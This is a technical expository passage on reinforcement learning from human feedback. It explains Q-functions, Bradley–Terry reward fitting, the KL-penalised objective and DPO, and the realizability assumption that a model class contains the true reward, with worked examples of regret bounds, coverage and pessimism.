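# Model classes for reward and Q-functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the assumption that they contain the truth

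## Background: learning rewards and values from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what the system does. In RLHF, people judge outputs instead, most often by picking the better of two, and a statistical procedure infers a reward function from their judgments. Early work applied RLHF to control tasks such as Atari games, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component of today's post-training, the steps that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. The other components are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

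A method that infers a function from data searches a set of candidate functions, and theorems about RLHF usually assume that this set contains the right one. They may assume this for one or both of the reward function, which scores an action in a state, and the Q-function, which also counts the rewards expected to follow that action.

### Decision processes and the Q-function

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P$ is the transition function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps before the task ends. Many formulations also multiply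 a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

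For an optimal policy, $V(s)$ is simply the largest Q-value available in $s$.

Suppose a user sends an assistant a vague factual question. The assistant can guess at an answer, which earns 0.6 and ends the exchange, or ask what the user meant, which earns nothing by itself. If it asks, the user clarifies with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves, for a reward of 0. After a clarification, a short answer earns 1 and a long one earns 0.4. With $\gamma=1$, the best second step is the short answer, so the clarified state has value 1 and asking has a Q-value of $0+0.8\times1+0.2\times0=0.8$. That beats the 0.6 from guessing, although asking has the lower immediate reward. If the policy instead chooses between the short and long answers by a coin flip, the clarified state is worth only 0.7, the Q-value of asking falls to 0.56, and guessing becomes the better first move. The rewards are the same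 in both cases, so a Q-function depends on the policy as well as the task.

The discount factor matters just as much. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a short corridor in which the only reward is 1 for entering the goal cell at one end. At $\gamma=0$, only the final step into the goal has a Q-value above zero. At $\gamma=1$, the two directions have equal Q-values in the middle cell, since the agent can still reach the goal after a detour. At $\gamma=0.9$, the step along the shortest route has the highest Q-value.

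### A response as one action or as many

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are two standard ways to treat text generation as a decision process, which *CPGD (2025)*, a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, calls response-level and token-level.

At the response level, the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and the episode then ends. This problem is a contextual bandit, and because it has only one step, its Q-function equals its reward function. Lambert presents this as the usual setting for RLHF, with essentially no transitions and no discounting, though multi-turn conversations can require a longer horizon.

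At the token level, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token, so it is deterministic. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token earns zero reward except the end-of-response token, which earns the reward of the whole response. The Q-function therefore differs from the reward. For a partial response and a next token, it is the expected reward of the finished response when the policy writes the rest. For instance, once the first sentence has answered a factual question, ending the response may have a high Q-value and starting another paragraph a low one, while the immediate reward for starting that paragraph is zero.

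The classical pipeline mixes the two descriptions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that it fits the reward as if for a bandit and then runs reinforcement learning token by token.

### From comparisons to a reward

The pipeline starts from a language model already trained to imitate good answers, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This model produces pairs of responses to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. The next stage fits a reward function to these preferences, and the last stage optimises the policy against the fitted reward. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, used 33,000 prompts for the reward stage and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In control tasks the stages often alternate, and people compare new behaviour as the policy changes.

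Fitting requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ equal the difference of their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

With a reward gap of 0, people choose each response half the time. They pick the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the formula to a model of noisy judgment. In this model, each response has a latent reward, which the person perceives with random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). The person then picks the response with the higher perceived reward.

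Given $n$ comparisons in which $y_w^i$ beat $y_l^i$ on prompt $x^i$, maximum likelihood selects the function that makes the observed choices most probable:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{M}}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(r(x^i,y_w^i)-r(x^i,y_l^i)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model class, the set of functions that the search covers. For robots and games, the same formula applies to whole trajectories, with the sum of rewards along each trajectory in place of $r(x,y)$. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the function is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train a policy, and a function that predicts comparisons well may still lead to a suboptimal policy.

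### The penalised objective and its solution

The last stage does not simply maximise the fitted reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta>0$ sets the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the main reason for the penalty: the fitted reward is accurate only near the kind of text on which people gave their judgments.

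This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ as the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective for each prompt into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The argument allows $\pi$ to be any probability distribution whatever; a particular network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$.

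Suppose a model receives factual questions, for which short answers are better, and essay requests, for which long ones are better. On a factual question, the short answer has reward 1 and the long one 0, and the reference policy writes the short one only 20% of the time. The optimal policy writes it 40% of the time at $\beta=1$, about 65% at $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta=0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ also amplifies errors in the reward. If the fitted gap between two responses is off by 0.5, the odds between them are off by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 148 at $\beta=0.1$. The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* use both 0.5 and 0.1, so the larger factor arises at a value of $\beta$ used in practice.

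Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the closed form for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, so one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward function.

At the token level the penalised objective has a Q-function of its own, the soft Q-function. In the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues it satisfies

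$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

with $V^*=0$ once the response has ended, and the optimal policy picks each token with probability $e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives back the closed form above. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function. It follows that the raw output scores of any language model are the soft Q-function of some reward, though perhaps a very irregular one.

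### What comparisons leave open

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to $r(x,y)$ leaves every probability unchanged. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts in the DPO paper. So if a fitted reward function assigns 3 to a good essay and 1 to a good factual answer, this doesn't show that people value the essay more, because the two respond to different prompts and were never compared. Analysts remove this ambiguity by convention, for example by making the average reward zero for every prompt. The scale of the rewards is not arbitrary, because doubling them all would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one, and enough data would reveal the difference.

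Comparisons between responses determine the rewards for single tokens even less precisely. If $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that is zero for finished responses, we can add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each token without changing the comparison. Over a whole response the additions telescope to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for both responses to a prompt. "The true reward" therefore always means one member of a family of equivalent rewards, chosen by convention.

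### Choices that reveal Q-values

Some data about people contain no side-by-side comparisons. A log may record only what a driver or a doctor did in each situation. Econometricians have long analysed such records with the dynamic discrete choice model, which assumes that people look ahead. In state $s$ the person feels a private random shock $\epsilon(a)$ for each action and takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\epsilon(a)$. The analyst never sees the shocks. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with unit scale, the probability of each action is

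$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

Li, Yang and Wang (2023) use this rule to model feedback in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their data are trajectories of one person's states and actions, with no rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$ in $Q$ measures how far ahead the person looks. When $\gamma=0$, the person considers only the immediate reward.

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$, so if someone takes one action twice as often as another in the same state, its Q-value is higher by $\log 2\approx0.69$. The choices don't determine the level of $Q$ in each state, just as they don't determine the level of the reward for each prompt. Li and colleagues fix the level of $Q$ by setting the Q-value of one action to zero in every state. Recovering rewards from Q-values also requires the Bellman equation.

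The exchange with the vague question shows how much foresight affects choices. Suppose a person plays the assistant's part and chooses by this rule. At $\gamma=0$, they compare a reward of 0 for asking with 0.6 for guessing, and ask 35% of the time. At $\gamma=1$, they expect to choose the short answer 65% of the time after a clarification, which makes asking worth 0.63, and they ask 51% of the time. An analyst who took the actions as direct evidence of immediate reward would conclude that the person with $\gamma=1$ sees a small benefit in the question itself, although its reward is zero.

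That calculation follows Li and colleagues' definition of value, which leaves the shocks out of the person's future rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, includes them. The value of a state is then $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is higher because the person expects to choose whichever action the shocks make best. Under this convention, the same far-sighted person asks 63% of the time. Li and colleagues remark that the choice of convention doesn't make their analysis harder, but it does change which rewards fit a given record of behaviour.

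Kang also proves that the model is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning model in which the person feels no shocks and instead gains from keeping their behaviour varied. When their scales match, the two models predict identical data, so they cannot be distinguished by observing actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the rule reduces to the classical multinomial logit when $\gamma=0$. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

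### From tables to model classes

With few states and actions, an analyst could store each reward and Q-value in a table and estimate the entries one by one. This is impossible for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens, while InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. Murphy describes the general problem, the curse of dimensionality. When a state consists of several parts, each additional part multiplies the number of states, and exact calculation becomes intractable. Analysts therefore search a restricted class of functions, so that data about one state also informs the estimates for others.

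A table has a separate entry for every state-action pair, so it can represent any function but gives no estimate for pairs missing from the data. A linear class consists of weighted sums $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$ of features the analyst picks in advance. A table is the special case with one indicator feature per pair. A neural network learns its features by adjusting the weights in its layers. The usual reward model is the language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs into groups using questions such as "is the answer longer than 100 words?" and assigns one number to each group.

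The choice of class determines which patterns the search can find. A table with four entries can represent a preference for short factual answers and long essays, but a linear class with length as its only feature cannot, because a single weight must favour either long answers or short ones for every prompt. Adding a second feature, equal to length on essay requests and zero elsewhere, lets the linear class represent this preference too. Li and colleagues assume that their class "is rich enough to capture" both the reward and the Q-function, and they suggest neural networks or kernel functions (flexible functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs) as practical choices.

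## What it means for a class to contain the true reward

For reward functions, "rich enough" has an exact meaning, which theorists call realizability. Suppose that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^*$. A model class $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies realizability if, for some member $r$ and some function $f$ of the prompt,

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+f(x)\qquad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and response }y.$$

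A class contains the true reward, up to an added term $f$ that depends only on the prompt, exactly when some member of the class gives the correct choice probability for every pair of responses to every prompt. The term $f$ appears because comparisons cannot determine the level of the reward for each prompt.

The condition requires the class to contain the true reward exactly. It fails if the best function in the class is off by 0.001 on even one response, including a response that nobody has ever compared with another.

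### The answer-length example

In a small example, each prompt is either a factual question or an essay request, and has two possible responses, one short and one long. The true reward is 1 for a short answer to a factual question or a long essay, and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people therefore pick the better response 73% of the time.

Let $\ell(y)$ be 0 for a short response and 1 for a long one. The length-only class, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta\,\ell(y)$, lacks the true reward, since $\theta$ would have to be $-1$ for factual questions and $+1$ for essay requests. Adding a feature $e(x)$, equal to 1 for essay requests and 0 for factual questions, doesn't help, because it raises both responses to a prompt by the same amount and cancels. The class needs the product of the two features, called an interaction term:

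$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta_1\,\ell(y)+\theta_2\,e(x)\,\ell(y).$$

Now the long response scores $\theta_1$ more on factual questions and $\theta_1+\theta_2$ more on essay requests, so $\theta_1=-1$ and $\theta_2=2$ reproduce the true differences. These weights assign a reward of 0 to a short factual answer and $-1$ to a long one, while the true rewards are 1 and 0. Both assigned rewards are too low by 1, which is a permitted shift $f(x)$, so the class satisfies realizability.

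Any limit on the weights is part of the definition of the class. Theorems usually assume a bound on the length of the weight vector, and a bound of 2 would exclude the vector $(-1,2)$, whose length is about 2.24.

### Approximation, fit, identification and coverage

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network comes within that tolerance. The network may have to grow as the tolerance shrinks, so this property of a sequence of ever larger classes does not establish realizability, which concerns one fixed class. Suppose that the true reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 with the length of the answer. A staircase function with 10 equal steps comes within 0.05 of it and one with 100 steps within 0.005, but no staircase matches it exactly. The remaining distance is the approximation error. *A Theoretical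 Survey on Foundation Models* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the generalization error, which is the gap between a function's performance on its training data and on new data. More data reduces the generalization error but not the approximation error.

A good fit to the training data doesn't establish realizability either. If all the training prompts are factual questions, the length-only class fits them perfectly with $\theta=-1$ but still lacks the true reward. An imperfect fit doesn't rule realizability out, because in the example even the true reward fails to predict 27% of choices. A function that matched every recorded choice would have to reproduce people's mistakes.

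Identification is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one reward function. If a class has a weight for politeness but every answer in the data is equally polite, the choices give no information about that weight. The class then contains the true reward along with many wrong ones that predict the same choices.

Coverage is a matter of degree and depends on both the data and the policy. If essay requests make up 1% of the comparisons but half of the prompts in use, the data are enough to identify the right essay length, but the estimate will be imprecise.

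### From likelihood to regret

What realizability buys is easiest to see for a class with finitely many members, $|\mathcal{M}|$ in number. The aim is to bound the regret, which is the true reward that a policy loses on average by not giving the best response. The argument starts from $n$ independent comparisons. Write $L(r)$ for the log-likelihood, the sum over comparisons of the log-probability that $r$ assigns to the recorded choice. Maximum likelihood picks the member $\hat r$ with the largest $L$. If the class contains the true reward, then $r^*$ was one of the candidates, and so

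$$L(\hat r)\ \ge\ L(r^*).$$

**This is the step that uses realizability.** Everything after it relies on other assumptions.

A function with wrong choice probabilities is unlikely to reach the likelihood of the true one. To measure how wrong $r$ is, let $P_r(o)$ be the probability that it gives to outcome $o$ of a comparison, and define

$$h^2(r)=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_o\sqrt{P_r(o)\,P_{r^*}(o)}\Big],$$

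where the expectation is over the pairs that people compare. This squared Hellinger distance is zero when the probabilities agree. Because the outcomes really do follow $P_{r^*}$, each comparison contributes one factor to the following expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\frac12(L(r)-L(r^*))}\Big]=\big(1-h^2(r)\big)^n\le e^{-n h^2(r)}.$$

A positive random quantity seldom exceeds its mean by a large factor (Markov's inequality). So, except with probability $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$,

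$$\tfrac12\big(L(r)-L(r^*)\big)\le -n\,h^2(r)+\log\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\delta}.$$

Adding up these small failure probabilities over the class shows that the inequality holds for every member at once, except with probability $\delta$. In particular it holds for $\hat r$, whose left-hand side is at least zero by realizability. Therefore $h^2(\hat r)\le\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$. For a choice between two responses, the squared error in the choice probability is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance, which gives

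$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n},$$

with $\hat p$ and $p^*$ as the fitted and true probabilities. Results of this kind are classical in statistics. *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on representation learning, adapts one to reinforcement learning, also under the assumption that the class contains the truth.

The next step converts probabilities into rewards. The logistic function $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. If all reward gaps lie between $-R$ and $R$, its slope over that range is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa=2+e^R+e^{-R}$, so an error in probability corresponds to an error at most $\kappa$ times as large in the reward gap. This factor is 5.1 for $R=1$ and 150 for $R=5$. The factor grows with $R$ because $\sigma$ is flatter at larger gaps. For example, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is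 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, and telling these rates apart takes a great many comparisons.

Coverage supplies the last link. Let $y^*$ be the truly best response to a prompt and $\hat y$ the one with the highest fitted reward. Since $\hat r(\hat y)\ge\hat r(y^*)$,

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y)\ \le\ \big[r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y)\big]-\big[\hat r(y^*)-\hat r(\hat y)\big].$$

The loss is thus no larger than the error in one estimated gap. Suppose that the pair $(y^*,\hat y)$ comes up at most $C$ times as often in use as in the data. Then

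$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the answer-length example, let the class contain every function whose gap between long and short is one of 21 evenly spaced values from $-R$ to $R$, separately for each kind of prompt. That makes $21^2=441$ functions, including the true reward for both $R=1$ and a version of the example with gaps of 5. With $\delta=0.05$ and equal numbers of both prompts in the data and in use ($C=1$), the bounds are:

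| Comparisons | Typical error in choice probability | Regret, gaps up to 1 | Regret, gaps up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.095 | 0.48 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.22 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

With gaps of 1, choosing the wrong length for one kind of prompt gives an average regret of 0.5, so a bound of 0.48 guarantees the right length for both. With gaps of 5, the regret cannot exceed 5, so the first two entries in the last column guarantee nothing. If essay requests make up only 1% of the data, $C$ rises to 50, and the same guarantee takes about 100,000 comparisons instead of 2,000.

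These are worst-case figures. With gaps of 1, a majority vote over 51 comparisons for each kind of prompt would find the better length more than 99.9% of the time. The bound is useful because of how it scales, since a class a million times larger adds only about 14 to the logarithm.

With the length-only class, the argument breaks at its first inequality. On balanced data no single weight can beat a coin flip, which has an average log-likelihood of $-0.693$ per comparison, while the true reward has $-0.582$. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, keep this shortfall in their analysis. They write $l(r)$ for the expected log-likelihood per comparison and $\hat l(r)$ for its average in the data, and they prove that

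$$l(r^*)-l(\hat r)\ \le\ 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal{M}}\big|l(r)-\hat l(r)\big|+\inf_{r\in\mathcal{M}}\big[l(r^*)-l(r)\big].$$

The supremum is the error from finite data and shrinks as $n$ grows. The infimum is the approximation error, which is zero under realizability but stays at 0.111 for the length-only class, however many comparisons people make.

### Classes with infinitely many members

A linear class with real-valued weights has infinitely many members, so $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ is infinite and the bound is useless. A bound for such a class can instead count functions only up to a small difference. A covering number is the number of functions needed so that every member is within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. A bracketing number counts pairs of functions, each with a lower and an upper function at most $\varepsilon$ apart, needed so that every member's choice probabilities lie between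 the two functions of some pair.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses brackets of width $1/n$. Replacing a member's probabilities with the upper function of its bracket multiplies the relevant expectation by at most $(1+1/n)^n$, which is less than $e\approx2.72$. The proof then works with the logarithm of the bracketing number in place of $\log|\mathcal{M}|$, apart from constants. For linear rewards with $d$ weights, this logarithm is of order $d\log n$. It grows slowly because refining a grid of weights multiplies the number of functions but only adds to the logarithm. With two weights, halving the spacing gives four times as many functions and adds 1.4 to the logarithm.

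The number of weights matters much more. With 4,000 features and 21 possible values for each weight, the logarithm of the class size is about 12,200, and the finite-class bound on the typical error in choice probability is 0.86 after 33,000 comparisons. No such error can exceed 1, so the guarantee is too weak to use even if realizability holds exactly.

Papers routinely extend results from finite to infinite classes by replacing the size of the class with a covering number. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) does this for classes of transition functions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes a finite class for clarity and refers to covering numbers for the extension. Both papers assume that the class contains the truth. *Greedy Sampling* also covers preferences that need not come from any reward function, where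 it assumes that the class contains the true choice probabilities.

### Linear rewards and the need for pessimism

The regret bound above depends on $\hat y$, which nobody knows in advance, so the data must cover every response that the fitted reward might favour. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows how badly learning can fail without this coverage, even when the class contains the true reward.

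They assume a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with $d$ known features. For a language model, the features $\phi$ are typically the output of the network without its last layer. InstructGPT's training adjusted the features as well, and Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to simplify the analysis. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the typical error in reward gaps over the compared pairs is at most a constant times

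$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

plus a small correction when the data leave some weights undetermined. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible gaps, so $1/\gamma$ plays the part of $\kappa$, and $d$ takes the place of the logarithm of the class size.

But a small error over the compared pairs need not mean a good policy. Their counterexample has a single prompt, four responses and the true weights $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$:

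| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $-0.9$ | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $-1$ | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $0$ | one with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $0.1$ | none |

The best response is $a_4$. Only the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$ gives information about the first weight, and the worse response, $a_2$, has a 27% chance of winning it. If $a_2$ wins and $n$ is large, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks $a_1$, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of $a_4$. More data doesn't help, because every additional comparison is of the other pair. Zhu and colleagues prove an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. The mean squared error over the compared pairs barely increases, since with 500 comparisons, an error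 of 2 in the first weight adds only $4/500=0.008$.

Zhu and colleagues fix this with pessimism, scoring each policy by the lowest value it gets from any weight vector compatible with the data, rather than by a single fitted reward. This lowers the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which depend on the uncertain first weight. The score of $a_4$ stays close to 0.1 because it depends only on the second weight, which can be estimated well from the data. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted weights converged in the directions that the data covered, but the policy based on them alone stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss went towards zero. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with good coverage, no method can improve on pessimism's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

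Realizability matters here for two reasons. First, the lowest value in the compatible set is a valid lower estimate only if the set contains the true weights, which requires the class to contain the true reward. Second, the data include no comparisons with $a_4$, so we have to infer its advantage over $a_3$ from comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$. This works if the reward is linear, because $a_4$'s features differ from $a_3$'s in the same way that $a_1$'s differ from $a_2$'s. If the two features interacted, as they do in the answer-length example, the same calculation could lead us to choose a bad response with great confidence.

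Zhu and colleagues cannot search exactly over the compatible weights of a neural network, so they suggest approximations. They also see their result as a rationale for InstructGPT's penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy near text that the data cover.

### General classes

Zhu and colleagues also extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but part of that bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, even though the class still contains the true reward. The difficulty comes from measuring error as distance between weights, since weights that are far apart can give the same reward. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

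Zhan and colleagues avoid this by working with likelihoods throughout. Their compatible set $\mathcal{R}$ consists of every function in the class whose log-likelihood comes within a set margin of the maximum. They then choose

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed reference distribution, for instance the one that produced the data. They subtract its reward because comparisons reveal only differences, so the reward of one policy by itself has no lower estimate. The assumption $r^*\in\mathcal{M}$ enters where they show that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward with high probability. With $N(1/n)$ as the bracketing number, the regret relative to any target policy is at most a constant times

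$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(N(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ now involves only the target policy, not every policy the method might choose. Each function in the class has an average error in the reward gap between the target and the reference, and a typical error over the compared pairs. $C$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second. If the target is the reference itself, $C$ is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the one that generated the data.

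Because $C$ is a maximum over the class, enlarging the class can raise $C$ but never lower it. For the class of all functions, $C$ can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio of a response's frequency under the target policy to its frequency in the data. For a small linear class, $C$ can be much lower, as the untested response $a_4$ illustrates. A richer class therefore makes realizability more plausible, but it also raises the bracketing number and requires the data to have better coverage.

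Zhan and colleagues prove that poor coverage can make every method fail when people compare whole sequences of actions. A two-step example shows the core of one proof. Suppose the data contain only the sequences AB and BA, and the class has two rewards, one giving 1 point for each A and the other 1 point for each B. Both rewards give AB and BA a total of 1 point, so every comparison has even odds whichever reward is true. The best sequence is AA under one reward and BB under the other. Even with unlimited data, any policy falls at least 1 point short of the best sequence under one of the rewards, although the class contains the true reward and the data include both actions at both steps.

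Finding $\hat\pi$ is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the strict set $\mathcal{R}$ with a penalty on poorly fitting rewards. The factor $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of total reward, which may grow with the number of steps. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the method needs further classes that contain them.

### The linear assumption in recent theory

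Luo and colleagues object that earlier analyses largely used model classes of limited expressive power and neglected the bias that arises when the class doesn't contain the true reward. Their theorem lets the network's size grow with the data and includes the approximation error in the bound. Other recent work still assumes that the true reward is linear. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, assumes "linear reward realizability" on fixed features and describes this type of assumption as standard.

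*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption when studying the last stage of the pipeline, where the policy is trained against a reward. It also assumes that the true rewards of responses are available, so its results leave out errors from learning the reward from comparisons. Its policies have the exponential form that solves the penalised objective when the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. If the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, the policy class therefore contains the optimal policy.

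Linearity does a great deal of work in their proofs. On a sample of prompts, with the scale of the reward set so that $\beta=1$, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where the matrix $V(\theta)$ averages, over prompts, the covariance of the features of the policy's responses. If $V(\theta)$ is always invertible, the gradient vanishes only at $\theta^*$. A finite sample of prompts then suffices to recover the true weights exactly, with no estimation error at all. A nonlinear true reward has no $\theta^*$ to recover.

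Li, Yi and colleagues consider invertibility unrealistic for language models, whose features tend to occupy only part of the available space. Their main theorem assumes instead that the part of any feature vector outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The learned policy's loss then falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, with no explicit dependence on the number of features. Simulations with 24 and 32 features matched this rate. The paper's impact statement warns that the bounds may miss risks when human preferences are complex and nonlinear. It adds that using them in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification "could lead to an underestimation of alignment errors".

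## Recovering a reward through the Q-function

Comparisons between responses are direct evidence about rewards, so the guarantees above assume only that the class contains the reward function. Under the dynamic discrete choice model, a record of one person's actions instead reveals that person's Q-values, and the analyst has to work out the reward from them. The method Li and colleagues propose for such records therefore needs a class that contains both the reward function and the Q-function.

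### Roots in econometrics

In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled one man's decisions about when to replace bus engines. Rust's procedure takes a candidate reward function, solves the whole decision problem for it, calculates the probability of the recorded decisions under that solution, and then tries a better candidate. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, note that the procedure becomes intractable as the number of states grows.

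*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine the differences between Q-values. This lets an analyst estimate rewards without repeatedly solving the decision problem.

Li and colleagues start from this inversion. Econometricians had mostly studied what happens as the sample grows without limit, and assumed that the data cover all states and actions well. Li and colleagues prove bounds for a finite number of trajectories, and they use pessimism so that the data need to cover only the states and actions that the best policy leads to.

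### One class for two functions

The data are $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The paper's richness assumption (Assumption 3.1) is that, for each step $h$, a class $\mathcal{M}_h$ of functions with values between 0 and $H$ contains both the reward $r_h$ and the Q-function $Q_h$.

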